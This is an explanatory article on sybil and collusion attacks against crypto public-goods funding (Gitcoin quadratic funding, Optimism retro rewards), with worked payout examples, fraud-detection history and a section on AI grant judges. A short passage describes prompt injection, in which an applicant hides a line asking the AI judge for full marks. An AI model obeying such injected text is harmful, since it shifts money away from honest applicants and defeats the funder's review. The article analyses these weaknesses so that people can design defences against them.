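# Sybil and collusion attacks on crypto public goods funding, and what they teach about AI judges that allocate money

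## How do quadratic funding, retroactive rewards and AI judges share out money?

A public good is something that many people can use without paying, such as open-source software. Users can wait for somebody else to pay, so voluntary giving tends to leave public goods short of money. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Since 2019, cryptocurrency communities have tried new ways of dealing with it, mainly in two programmes. Gitcoin is a crowdfunding and grants platform for projects around Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that also runs programs). It tops up small donations by a rule called quadratic funding. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has paid retroactive rewards for work already finished. More recently, some organisers have added language models to score applicants.

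### Quadratic funding

The rule comes from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*; Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum. Take the square root of each person's donation, add up the roots, and square the sum:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's donation, and F is the total the project receives, including donations. Suppose four people give $25 each. The square root of 25 is 5, the four roots add up to 20, and 20 squared is 400, so the project receives $400. The donors gave $100 of that, and the other $300 is the subsidy. If one person gives the whole $100, the root is 10 and its square is 100, so the project receives the donor's $100 and no subsidy.

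The squares and roots in the formula cancel out free-riding. In the four-donor project, one more dollar from any donor raises F by about $4, so giving makes sense even to a donor who values a dollar of project funding at only 25 cents. Donors stop giving when another dollar of funding is worth 25 cents to each of them, and therefore a dollar to the group, which is the point where spending should stop. Buterin and colleagues prove the general case under strong assumptions: donors act alone and in their own interest, they ignore what the subsidy costs, and the organiser can tell one citizen from another. The last assumption is hard to meet on a blockchain, where donors pay from wallets, which are accounts that anyone can open in any number without giving a name.

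The formula also has no ceiling, while the sponsors' money does. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe how Gitcoin handles this. A round has a list of projects that the organisers have vetted by hand, a closing date, and a matching pool of fixed size, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. When the round closes, Gitcoin works out each project's raw subsidy (F minus the donations) and multiplies all the raw subsidies by one common factor, so that together they exactly use up the pool. Here are three invented projects that share a pool of $600:

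| Project | Donations | F | Raw subsidy | Paid from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × $25 | $400 | $300 | $150 |
| B | 1 × $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| C | 10 × $10 | $1,000 | $900 | $450 |

Each of the three projects raised $100. The raw subsidies total $1,200, twice the pool, so each project gets half of its raw subsidy. If ten more people give $10 each to project C, its raw subsidy rises to $3,800 and A's payment drops from $150 to about $44, even though A's donations haven't changed. Under a fixed pool, then, fake donors cost the sponsor nothing extra, because the added subsidy comes out of the other projects' payments.

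Buterin and colleagues foresaw the budget problem and proposed a capital-constrained version, which pays a project its donations plus a fraction α of its raw subsidy. The table uses the same arithmetic, with α equal to one half. At Gitcoin, nobody knows α until the donations are in. Most rounds also have a matching cap, which limits the share of the pool that any one project can receive. Any excess goes to projects below the cap.

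### Retroactive funding

Donors in a quadratic round often have to guess what a project will achieve. Retroactive funding avoids this by paying for results. The rationale, according to Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding*, is that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be useful. In Optimism's programme, first called RetroPGF and later Retro Funding, software developers, researchers and community organisers applied after finishing their work and submitted evidence of its effect. Evaluators chosen through Optimism's governance, called "badgeholders", judged the evidence. According to Gitcoin's *Optimism RetroPGF*, winners received a single payment in OP, the network's own token, with no further milestones to meet, and the payments totalled more than 60 million OP. OP Labs' *RetroDAO Badge holder instructions* told badgeholders to fund benefits that nobody could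 easily restrict to paying customers, and to prioritise projects without any realistic business model when money was short. The electorate was small. Optimism's *RetroPGF2* records that 69 of 71 badgeholders voted in the second round on how to divide 10 million OP.

In 2025 Optimism began using formulas for much of this judging. They computed monthly rewards from data such as blockchain activity and the number of projects that rely on a given piece of software. Badgeholders voted on the formulas instead of the projects, but Optimism acknowledged in *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* that many chose whichever formula most benefited their favourite projects. It therefore dropped the vote and left the formulas to Open Source Observer, a group that measures open-source work. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) then announced that the programme would pause for at least twelve months while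 the network turned towards business customers.

### AI judges

Neither the number of donors nor the number of transactions measures the quality of the work. Six of the eight round managers whom Miller and colleagues interviewed complained that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. Reading every application carefully would help, but it takes experts many hours. AI judges, which are language models that score or rank submitted work, are attractive because they could save that time.

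*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the submission or submissions, C is the context (the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples), and R is the verdict. The verdict is usually a score for one submission, a preference between two, or a ranking of three or more. In a grant round, the funder writes C and the applicant writes most of X. This matters for security because the model takes in both together.

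A grant-review system called SAGE shows the steps in detail. Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, started from a foundation's rubric, its written scoring guide, and broke eight criteria into 37 subcriteria and 228 small checks, such as whether the budget fits the planned activities. For each subcriterion the program retrieves evidence from places fixed in advance: first the relevant parts of the application form, then the text of attachments and summaries of linked pages. If a document is missing, the program tells the model so. The model then receives the evidence together with the checklist and scoring rules, and returns a record with a score, the evidence for it, strengths, weaknesses and a rationale. Ordinary arithmetic does the rest. A criterion's score is the weighted average of its subcriteria,

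score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

so that a subcriterion score of 0.8 with weight 2 and another of 0.5 with weight 1 give 0.7. A human reviewer can open the record, strike out a claim or change the score.

Other judges are much simpler. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, pasted two British research funders' criteria into the prompt and had several models score 2,267 applications from 1 to 6. A model may score the same text differently on each run, so they ran most of the models ten times per application, with slightly different wording, and averaged the scores.

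The best of Thelwall and colleagues' models, Gemma 3 27B, had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order and 0 none. Individual reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other (0.24), and the model's agreement with them was slightly lower (0.19). Members of the final selection panels agreed much more with each other (0.38) than with the model (0.14). The models were small by current standards and were given only two sections of each application, so these results are weak evidence of the best a funder could do today. SAGE's agreement with the foundation's original reviews was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance. It rose to 0.58 when reviewers scored the applications again with SAGE's draft in front of them, though some of that rise may simply be reviewers following the draft.

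Both tests found that the models gave higher scores than people did. Thelwall and colleagues also found that the models' scores varied less. In one call, the human scores had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for Gemma's averaged scores. If a funder pays in proportion to scores that all fall between 4.5 and 5, everyone gets nearly the same amount. If the funder pays by rank, or only above a cut-off, raising a score by a tenth of a point can decide who gets any money.

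An AI allocator is a funding system in which AI scores determine some or all of the payout. The funder can divide the whole pool by score or combine scores with donations. Regen Coordination (2025) combined them in a Gitcoin round where half the matching followed donations and half followed an impact score that human reviewers had settled after reading AI reports. In the earlier example of three projects sharing $600, suppose a judge gives A and C a 6 each and gives B, which has a single donor, an 8. If the quadratic formula divides half the pool, A, B and C get $75, $0 and $225. Dividing the other $300 in proportion to the scores gives them $90, $120 and $90. B now gets $120 instead of nothing, so it has a strong reason to care what the judge reads.

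### What an attacker can corrupt

In a sybil attack, one person poses as many to gain influence or money. The term dates from 2002 and comes from research on computer networks. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistically extreme assumptions. In quadratic funding, the attacker splits one donation among several wallets to collect a larger subsidy.

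In collusion, separate people coordinate their donations, votes or scores for private gain, without needing false identities. Buterin and colleagues distinguish deals among participants from deals in which an outsider, or a project that stands to gain, bribes participants to act in a certain way. Collusion is harder to police than a Sybil attack because friends who honestly admire the same project may donate in much the same pattern as a cartel.

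Of the three methods, only AI judges are open to prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* describes a user who asks a model to summarise a document, but a hidden line in the document tells the model to list confidential content instead. A grant application could include a line that asks for full marks. Developers can train models to give such lines less weight, or mark the applicant's text as data, but according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, these measures impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

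Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. It describes a pressure on all these systems more than a particular attack, and it applies even when nobody lies. If a programme pays for transactions, builders will find ways to produce them, whether or not they are useful.

Under any of these methods, an attacker can try to corrupt three things: who counts as a participant, what evidence the judges see, and who does the scoring. In quadratic funding the donors are the judges, so a fake donor corrupts both the list of participants and the scoring. Retroactive funding has fewer judges and their identities are known, so fake voters are less of a worry. The remaining risks are inflated evidence and badgeholders who have friends among the applicants. An AI judge consists of a model, a rubric and a set of weights, and whoever chooses those has power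 over every payout. Applicants normally have no say in that choice, but they supply the evidence, and a successful prompt injection in that evidence lets them control the scoring.

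## Why does quadratic funding reward fake and coordinated donors?

Quadratic funding pays its subsidy for pairs of donors. Multiplying out the square in the formula gives the sum of the donations plus 2√cᵢ√cⱼ for every pair of donors i and j. The four people who gave $25 each form six pairs, each adding 2 × 5 × 5 = $50, for a total subsidy of $300. A lone donor attracts no subsidy. Because n donors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the subsidy grows roughly with the square of their number (Pasquini, 2020, *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*). But the formula counts wallets, not people, so one person donating from two wallets counts as a pair.

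### One donor with many wallets

Suppose one person has c dollars to give and spreads them evenly over n wallets. Each wallet gives c/n, so the project receives

F = (n × √(c/n))² = n² × c/n = nc

If a donor splits $100 equally across four wallets, the project therefore receives $400, the same as if four real donors gave $25 each. If the donor also owns the project, they get their $100 back, and their profit before scaling is (n − 1)c. In a round with a fixed pool, the profit is α(n − 1)c, where α is again the fraction of the raw subsidies that the pool can cover.

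Take the three invented projects that shared a pool of $600, and let the owner of project B be its only donor. The owner gives the same $100 each time and changes only the number of wallets:

| Wallets behind B's $100 | Pool pays A | Pool pays B | Pool pays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $0 | $450 |
| 4 | $120 | $120 | $360 |
| 10 | $86 | $257 | $257 |
| 100 | $16 | $535 | $49 |

Projects A and C bear the whole loss.

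In the original paper, Buterin and colleagues considered a similar fraud in which α is 0.1 and one person poses as 20, giving x dollars under each name. The person pays in 20x and the project receives 0.1 × (20√x)² = 40x. They concluded that the fraud needs more than 1/α identities, here ten, to make a profit. But their calculation omits 90% of the direct donations, which the project also keeps under their rule. Including that money raises the total to 58x and makes the fraud profitable with only two identities, which pay in 2x while the project receives 2.2x. So an organiser can't rely on small frauds being unprofitable unless wallets cost money.

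Buterin and colleagues considered this kind of fraud simpler and more devastating than collusion, and wrote that a system unable to control it would become a "money pump". Their first priority was identity checks. They also proposed auditing small groups that receive large sums, and fining fraudsters well above the amount stolen to make up for undetected fraud.

### Could another formula remove the profit?

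The square root looks like the culprit, so an organiser might try to replace it. Joel_m and umarkhaneth, in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a post about Gitcoin's twentieth round in 2024, argue that no replacement can work if the organiser looks only at donation data. They call a rule sybil-resistant if no donor ever does better by splitting donations across wallets, whatever the amounts. The argument has four steps:

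1. Alice and Bob are two real donors. From the donations alone, the rule can't tell them apart from two wallets that belong to one person, Charlie, who set out to give as much as Alice and Bob together.
2. Since splitting never pays, the organiser can replace Alice and Bob with Charlie and get the same result.
3. The round now has one donor fewer. Merge another two, and keep going until a single donor gives the whole sum.
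4. Quadratic funding gives a lone donor no matching. The result stayed the same throughout, so the original crowd gets no matching either.

The definition only rules out gains from splitting a donation, so Charlie's single donation must bring the project at least as much as Alice's and Bob's did, but it could bring more. Treating the two amounts as equal therefore assumes slightly too much, but the conclusion still holds. Each merger leaves the project's funding the same or higher, and after the last merger the funding consists of donations alone, so there can't have been any matching at the start.

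The argument depends on a lone donor getting nothing, and an organiser could drop that premise. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, studied how a blockchain should divide a reward among miners, who contribute computing power. If each miner's share is proportional to computing power, nobody gains by splitting into several accounts or pooling with others, and the whole reward is still paid out. Chen and colleagues prove that, among rules that treat all miners alike, no other rule has all these properties for miners who care only about their average reward. If shares are proportional to the square root of computing power, one of two equal miners can raise its share from a half to two thirds by splitting equally into four accounts. If they are proportional to the square of computing power, miners gain by pooling.

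A grant round could copy the proportional rule and match every dollar at the same rate. The three projects that raised $100 each would then each get $200 in matching, however many wallets donated. This gives up the preference for projects with many donors, which was the point of quadratic funding. It is also easier to exploit. Miners can't recover the electricity they use to compete for their reward, but B's owner can use a single wallet to donate $100 to B, take it back and collect $200 in matching.

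Voting theory has much the same problem. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, examine rules under which voters never gain by repeating their vote and never lose by voting. Suppose a second voter joins with exactly the same preferences as an existing one. The result can't get better for them, because then repeating a vote would help, and it can't get worse, because then voting would hurt. It must stay the same, and the same argument applies to each further voter, so a thousand voters with identical preferences count for no more than one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that such a rule can't treat all the options alike.

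The remaining premise is that the organiser sees only donations. If the organiser knows that Alice and Bob are different people, nobody can merge them into Charlie, so the proof fails at its first step. Gitcoin's plan for the round relied partly on such knowledge, using Passport to estimate whether a wallet belongs to a distinct person. Its other tool, a discount for donors who give alike, uses only donation data, so it can reduce the profit from splitting but can't eliminate it, as Joel_m and umarkhaneth acknowledge. A score for the work itself is also outside information. In the Regen Coordination round, half of the matching followed the impact score, so extra wallets could raise only the other half.

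Another idea is to leave identity alone and make wallets expensive. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, tested it for token voting, where a wallet's votes depend on how many tokens it holds. They looked at concave rules, in which each further token adds fewer votes than the last; the square root is one. Suppose it costs a fee of g tokens to set up and use each wallet. An attacker with a tokens can then fill about a/(x + g) wallets with x tokens each. The best x depends on the rule and the fee but not on a, so for a large holder twice the tokens buy about twice the wallets and twice the votes. Voting power becomes proportional to wealth, which is what concave rules are supposed to prevent. Under the square root, the best wallet holds exactly as much as the fee, and the attacker gets

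votes = a ÷ (2√g)

An attacker with 10,000 tokens who pays a fee of one token per wallet can cast 5,000 votes from 5,000 wallets. An honest holder with the same 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes. Doubling the fee only reduces the attacker's total to about 3,536. A fee that rose with each additional wallet could work in principle, but the organiser would have to know which wallets belong to the same person.

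Bennett and colleagues applied this to 50 past votes at five blockchain organisations governed by token holders. To match all the votes on an average proposal at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an attacker would need $302.6 million under one token, one vote, but only about $75,000, split across many wallets, under square-root voting. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would buy 0.38% of the votes needed. Nobody carried out these attacks, and the estimates assume that honest holders each keep their tokens in one wallet and don't turn out in larger numbers to resist.

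The theorem is about voting, where the rule adds up the square roots. Quadratic funding also squares that sum, which makes the problem worse. With the same best split, a budget of *a* dollars produces funding of F = a²/(4g), where g is the cost of each wallet. If each wallet costs $1, a budget of $100 produces $2,500 and $200 produces $10,000. Doubling the budget quadruples the funding, and only the fixed pool limits it.

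### Deals between real people

Perfect identity checks would end all of this but would not stop collusion, because real people can collude without breaking any identity rule. Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* describes two such donors who each give a large sum M to a sham project that returns the money to them. Their raw subsidy is (2√M)² − 2M = 2M, which grows without limit as M grows. If they each give $10,000 and compete with projects A and C from the earlier example, they take $566 of the $600 pool and get their $20,000 back. A matching cap would reduce the amount they take.

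Pasquini analyses a more ordinary arrangement, reciprocal backing. Two project owners have c dollars each. If both give everything to their own projects, each project has a single donor and nobody gains. If each gives half to the other's project, both projects receive two donations of c/2:

F = (√(c/2) + √(c/2))² = 2c

Each owner has spent c and received 2c, a gain of c. An owner who accepts the partner's c/2 but keeps the whole of c at home does better still, with (√c + √(c/2))² ≈ 2.91c. The partner is left with half the original money. With $100 each and a pool large enough to pay the full subsidy, the gains are:

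| First owner | Second owner | First owner gains | Second owner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | $100 | $100 |
| Shares | Keeps all | −$50 | $191 |
| Keeps all | Keeps all | $0 | $0 |

Each owner earns more by keeping all the money, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the deal should collapse in a single round. But Gitcoin ran a round every two or three months in 2020, and owners who expect to meet again can agree to stop backing a partner who cheats. Pasquini calculates that this threat is enough to sustain the deal as long as a dollar in the next round is worth more than about 48 cents today.

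The threat deters cheating less when the pool is too small to pay the full subsidies. In two of the main categories of Gitcoin's seventh round, the pool covered only about a twentieth of the raw subsidies. At that rate, partners who both keep the deal gain $5 each, while one who cheats still gains $57, nearly all of it the other's money. For the deal to hold, a dollar in the next round must be worth at least about 91 cents today, so a modest risk that the programme will close could break it.

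Larger rings cope better with a scarce pool. Suppose 25 project owners each split $100 equally among all 25 projects. With an unlimited pool, a member makes money if more than 20% of the ring keeps its promise. That threshold rises to about 60% when the pool covers a twentieth of the subsidies, and to about 74% when it covers a fiftieth, as in parts of the eighth round. If everyone keeps the promise at the one-twentieth rate, each member gains $120 on $100, compared with $5 in a pair.

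In those two rounds, Pasquini found that roughly 20% of the contributions project teams made to other projects were reciprocated. Some of these teams may have sincerely admired each other's work. Deals to trade contributions should pay best between projects in categories with separate matching pools, because the partners don't compete for the same money. But Pasquini found more cross-category reciprocity than chance would produce in only one of the three main categories.

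Buterin and colleagues expected cheating among members to limit cartels as well. In their example, 100 people give $1,000 each with α at 0.1. The project receives $1 million and splits it equally, so each member nets $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing lowers everyone's share from $10,000 to $9,801 but saves the $1,000, and comes out $801 ahead. Because every member has this incentive to free-ride, the cartel should fall apart unless its members can monitor and punish each other. Monitoring is easy on a public blockchain, where anyone can look up which wallets donated, and it is unnecessary when one person controls all 100 wallets.

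For collusion, Buterin and colleagues suggested a modest α and the same audits of small, well-funded groups. They also considered letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, so that any participant could act against a suspected cartel, but worried about its effect on free speech.

### When donors care about each other

Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding spends too much on a project when its donors care about each other's benefit as well as their own, even if they have made no deal and mean no harm.

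Selfish donors in the four-donor project stop giving once another dollar of funding is worth 25 cents to each of them. Now suppose each donor values the others' benefits at a third of their own. When another dollar brings each donor only 12.5 cents of direct benefit, each still values it at 25 cents, counting their own 12.5 cents and a third of the 37.5 cents that goes to the other three. So they keep giving until the last dollar produces only 50 cents of direct benefit in total. The formula already compensates for donors ignoring each other's benefits, so their goodwill compensates a second time and the project gets too much funding.

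Whether this is waste depends on which benefits one counts. Miller and colleagues follow the usual practice in economics and count only the direct benefit to each person, because adding a friend's pleasure in it would count the same benefit twice. If the friend's pleasure is treated as a benefit in its own right, the ideal funding level is higher, and quadratic funding provides exactly that level.

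Miller and colleagues show who loses under a fixed pool by imagining two projects, one that benefits two people and another that benefits only one, with each person benefiting equally. The first project should get more money. But suppose the second project's beneficiary has many friends who get nothing from the project themselves and donate out of affection. As the number of friends grows, the second project's share approaches the entire pool.

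The arithmetic is the same whether the donors are friends or fake wallets. Miller and colleagues note that a sybil account can be treated as a person devoted to its creator. In *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) go further and write that there is no mathematical difference between natural and planned coordination. A rule that reduces matching for people who give together will therefore penalize loyal communities as well as cartels. Buterin and colleagues had already noticed this tension in their mechanism, which is meant to build communities but relies on its users having no strong ties outside it.

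In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin accepted that close-knit groups would receive less matching, because they can already raise money among themselves through social pressure or taxes and so need the subsidy less. A reader objected that people who care deeply about the environment, and fund every project that helps it, would lose their matching without having coordinated with anyone. Buterin conceded that the scheme puts people with genuinely strong preferences at a disadvantage.

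## What did attackers do in Gitcoin's rounds?

Gitcoin's users had begun to exploit these weaknesses by 2020. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) reproduces a public complaint about collusion from July 2020 and an open offer to pay people for donating. Gitcoin asked users to report such offers, since any one person invited into a scheme can expose it, and received about 35 reports in round 8. One person using many wallets has no partners who might report the scheme, but must pay a transaction fee for each donation on Ethereum. The attack is profitable only if the extra matching exceeds those fees. According to Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022), the fees fell sharply in round 7, when donors could first pay through zkSync, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.

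### Round 9 and the fraud tax

Round 9, in March 2021, had a matching pool of $500,000 and about 12,000 donors. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 9 Governance Brief* describes some crude attacks. One user ran several donor accounts without hiding that they belonged together, and Gitcoin deactivated the accounts. Another submitted several projects under the same name, and reviewers refused them. An impostor had posed as the blockchain project Lukso since round 7, when Gitcoin did not yet review new projects, and raised money until a community member complained.

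Gitcoin's *Quadratic Funding is under Sybil attack* counts splitting one project into several as a sybil attack, as well as splitting one donor into several. Under the plain formula, splitting a project gains nothing, because if every donor divides the same money evenly between two copies, each copy gets half the subsidy. Splitting can increase the total subsidy when a cap limits each project, or when the copies draw on separate pools. In round 9, the DROPS Foundation had two projects in different categories, with similar donors. Gitcoin already reduced matching for people who gave to the same projects, but only within a category, so the reduction didn't account for the overlap between these two. After a public dispute, Gitcoin stopped matching donations to one of them.

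Other donors had no interest in the pool and were probably farming airdrops, the free tokens that crypto projects often give early users when they launch a token. After round 8, several organisations gave tokens to people who had donated through Gitcoin. In round 9, tiny donations to long lists of projects multiplied, as analysts at the engineering firm BlockScience reported in Gitcoin's *Deterring Adversarial Behavior at Scale in Gitcoin Grants*. Some farmers apparently used scripts to donate from many Ethereum addresses, because earlier airdrops had taken their lists of recipients from Gitcoin's public data feed. Gitcoin noticed single accounts paying from multiple addresses and removed those donations from the feed.

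Airdrop farmers shift the matching money even though they don't want it, and they do so even if they give evenly to every project. Gitcoin warned that bots would skew the payouts if they picked projects likely to hand out tokens, but thought that a bot giving evenly would not have the same effect. The three invented projects A, B and C shared $600 as $150, $0 and $450. If a farmer sends $1 from each of ten wallets to B alone, the payments become $121, $117 and $362. If each wallet instead sends $1 to each of the three projects, they become $175, $64 and $360. Either way, B's owner gains without doing anything, and C, which has the most real donors, loses about $90.

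Project owners could also encourage farming. Some promised tokens to anyone who donated, which they could easily deliver because the blockchain shows who gave. Others only hinted at a reward. Gitcoin mentions Minerva, a project that emphasized that it would soon have a token but promised donors nothing. Maskbook, a well-funded company, released a token in February 2021 and gave some to people who had supported it in earlier rounds, while its project was still open for donations. When community members objected, it stopped accepting matching funds. Gitcoin would exclude a project from matching if there was clear evidence of an explicit offer, but left the community to judge hints. A rule against promises can't do much about a case like Maskbook's, since donors who have seen one project reward its supporters can expect the same from others.

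At the end of the round, a machine-learning model flagged 26,911 contributions by 1,995 donors. (A later report gives 1,486 donors.) Gitcoin calculated the payouts with and without the flagged contributions and paid every project the higher of the two amounts. This cost $33,014 more than the pool held, or 6.6% of the pool. Gitcoin called the extra cost the "fraud tax".

In the earlier example where project B's owner splits $100 among four wallets, paying each project the higher amount costs $150 + $120 + $450 = $720, so the fraud tax is $120. A and C receive what they would have received without the fraud, and B's owner keeps the stolen $120.

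Gitcoin accepted this because it had not checked the flags. It had too few reviewers for so many accounts, some of the suspected accounts might be genuine, and a project that gained from fake donors might have had nothing to do with them. It withheld the names of the affected projects for the same reason.

The fraud tax fell to $14,350 in round 10, or 2.1% of the pool. Gitcoin's *Grants Round 10 Governance Brief* took this as evidence that Gitcoin's defences were working. The tax fell again in round 11, to $5,787. But it counts only the accounts that Gitcoin flagged, so it can fall either because attackers give up or because they hide better. Gitcoin flagged only 8.9% of round 10's users, but its *Grants Round 12 Governance Brief* later estimated that 36.2% were sybils, a figure it marked as biased.

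In October 2021, Gitcoin (2021) asked its stewards, the community representatives who approve payouts, whether to keep paying the fraud tax. It recommended stopping, to remove the reward for fraud, and the stewards agreed. From then on, Gitcoin squelched the flagged accounts, removing their effect on the matching pool, and no longer compensated anyone. When it wrongly flagged a genuine donor, the projects that donor supported now lost the matching funds, a cost that sponsors had covered under the fraud tax.

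### How Gitcoin estimated the number of sybils

From round 11 on, Gitcoin combined human reviewers, fixed rules and a trained model. The reviewers examined random samples of accounts and recorded whether each looked like a sybil and how sure they were. The share of sybils in the samples gave an estimate for the whole round. To decide which accounts to squelch, according to Gitcoin, the system went through three steps:

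1. If a reviewer had confidently called the account a sybil, flag it. If the reviewer had given it a score of 0 or 0.2, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, if one of the rules covered the account, use the rule's score.
3. For all remaining accounts, use the model's score.

The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the account's data. It was trained on the reviewers' verdicts and the rules. Operators could also adjust its "aggressiveness". Gitcoin explained after round 11 that a setting of 50% is meant to give the most accurate classification overall, even if it wrongly flags some genuine users. Settings closer to 0% avoid false accusations but miss more sybils. Gitcoin used 30% in round 11.

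| Round | Estimated sybil share (interval) | Accounts flagged | Flags relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, September 2021 | 6.4% (3.6–9.3%) | 853 (5.3%) | 83% |
| 12, December 2021 | 16.4% (14.5–18.3%) | 8,100 (27.9%) | 170% |
| 13, March 2022 | 14.1% (12.8–15.4%) | 2,071 (11.9%) | 84% |
| 14, June 2022 | 22.1% (19.1–25.1%) | 16,073 (35.8%) | 162% |

The last column divides the number of flagged accounts by the estimated number of sybils. A figure above 100% means Gitcoin flagged more accounts than its reviewers would have if they had examined every account. (For round 11, Gitcoin's own counts of 853 flags and 1,127 estimated sybils give 76%, not 83%.) The ratio compares only totals, so in a round with 100 sybils, a system that flagged 100 genuine donors and no sybils would score 100%.

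Gitcoin could not measure how many of its flags were correct, because no independent list of the real sybils exists. Its list of "known" sybil accounts came from its own detection process. It also had a set of users it was sure were genuine, nicknamed Thor, and could use them to check for false accusations. That helps protect established users, but newcomers are easily mistaken for sybils and are the hardest to vouch for.

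Gitcoin admitted that it was not certain whether a user was part of an attack or only looked like it. Two reviewers could also disagree about the same account. One reviewer who read Chinese saw that a user's Chinese profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was gibberish. A colleague who didn't know the language might have given the user the benefit of the doubt. The published intervals may account for sampling error, but they can't correct for a mistake that most reviewers share.

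BlockScience's analysts give an example of how hard it is to identify attackers from donation records. Someone donates less than a dollar to each of ten projects that all seem likely to hand out tokens. The donor could be a bot or one of many accounts run by the same person. The donor could also be a real person with little money who likes these projects and hopes for a reward, and quadratic funding exists partly to give such people a stronger voice.

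Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, a manual for people who run their own rounds, advises them to look for suspiciously regular timing and amounts, donors who support only one project, and pairs of projects with the same donors. Loyal communities can produce many of the same patterns. When operators decide an account is a sybil, they change a number beside its donation from 1 to 0, and the donation no longer receives matching funds.

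### Videos, influencers and gifts

Gitcoin squelched nearly ten times as many accounts in round 12 as in round 11, and called the attacks extraordinary. In round 13 the number of flags fell by three quarters, and Gitcoin's *GR13 Governance Brief* concluded that the attacks had slowed. But the estimated share of sybils fell only from 16.4% to 14.1%, and the intervals around those estimates overlap. Flags fell partly because round 13 had fewer donors, and partly because the system went from flagging too many accounts to flagging too few.

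During round 13, reviewers examined accounts in batches, and the share they judged to be sybils jumped in the fifth. Gitcoin's hypothesis, still to be tested, was that the jump was linked to a video by a user called Imeosgo, who encouraged viewers to create sybil accounts and donate from them to collect airdrops. The video had a Chinese caption boasting of large winnings from earlier airdrops, and Gitcoin saw a surge of visitors from China around the same time. In the later discussion, the head of Gitcoin's fraud team called airdrop farming the largest known class of sybil attack and said it was unclear whether project owners had any connection with the people promoting it. Another participant expected such videos to leak every time, because anyone who wants thousands of fake donors has to reach a large audience.

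Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports that by round 14 its team had found cases in which influencers received money to announce that they thought a project was likely to give donors an airdrop. Gitcoin did not name the projects or explain how it had found out. The influencer earns a fee and the project gains donors and matching funds, while the followers get only a chance of free tokens. For a project's owner, this is safer than promising tokens directly, because the project itself has offered nothing. Many of the followers may also be real people with one account each, so identity checks would not exclude them.

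Gifts were harder to judge. In the middle of round 14, the social media project Lenster gave out POAPs (collectible digital badges), and community members reported a noticeable rise in donations. Gitcoin had not yet analysed the case when it published its report. Another project offered donors a special role on its chat server. Projects had long given out POAPs and few people thought of them as something to trade, so Gitcoin asked for a clearer definition of a forbidden exchange, and had to ask again after round 15.

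Gitcoin does not consider someone a sybil for donating from a single account in the hope of an airdrop. It always forbids donating to the same project from several accounts, and does not accept ignorance of the rule as an excuse.

### Over-flagging in round 14

Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of the 44,886 contributors in round 14. Based on its reviewers' samples, an estimated 9,916 contributors were sybils (interval 8,585 to 11,247), so the number flagged was 162% of the estimate (143% to 187%). Even if Gitcoin caught every sybil, about 6,200 of the flagged accounts, or 38%, would have been genuine by the reviewers' standard, and more if it missed any.

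Gitcoin traced the problem mainly to a budget cut. Its stewards had asked for fewer human reviews, and the number fell from 12,000 in round 13 to 3,000, which saved $10,000 to $15,000. With so few new reviews, the model relied too much on the rules, just as sybils became more common and the rules flagged more accounts. Human reviewers produced 641 of the flags, the rules 6,074 and the model 9,358. Gitcoin thought it unlikely that the extra flags had materially changed the results. The head of the fraud team said the system would automatically restore squelched accounts once they had more history, but conceded that some airdrop farmers were simply new users.

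Gitcoin reported $879,000 of "fraud tax mitigated" for this round, or 25.4%, but did not explain how it calculated the amount or what the percentage was a share of. According to its next report, the squelched accounts had donated only $337,143, so most of the $879,000 must be something other than their donations. If Gitcoin used the old definition, the figure is the matching money that moved from some projects to others when it squelched the suspects. That would include money taken from projects whose genuine supporters Gitcoin had wrongly flagged, so the figure would overstate the fraud. The rise from $5,787 in round 11 is a poor measure of how much fraud grew, because Gitcoin flagged nearly 19 times as many accounts.

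The head of the fraud team defended detection with a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 of them fake. Strict identity checks might fully verify only 20 people and partly verify another 20. Detection would let everyone take part and then remove perhaps 15 accounts, two of them by mistake, leaving seven fakes. A critic replied that Gitcoin couldn't know whether it was admitting 85 good participants or only 35, because its detection relied on guesses from past behaviour. The critic preferred to admit fewer people, all willing to prove who they were. The head of the fraud team answered that this would favour people with the time and ability to complete the checks.

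### A ring of project owners

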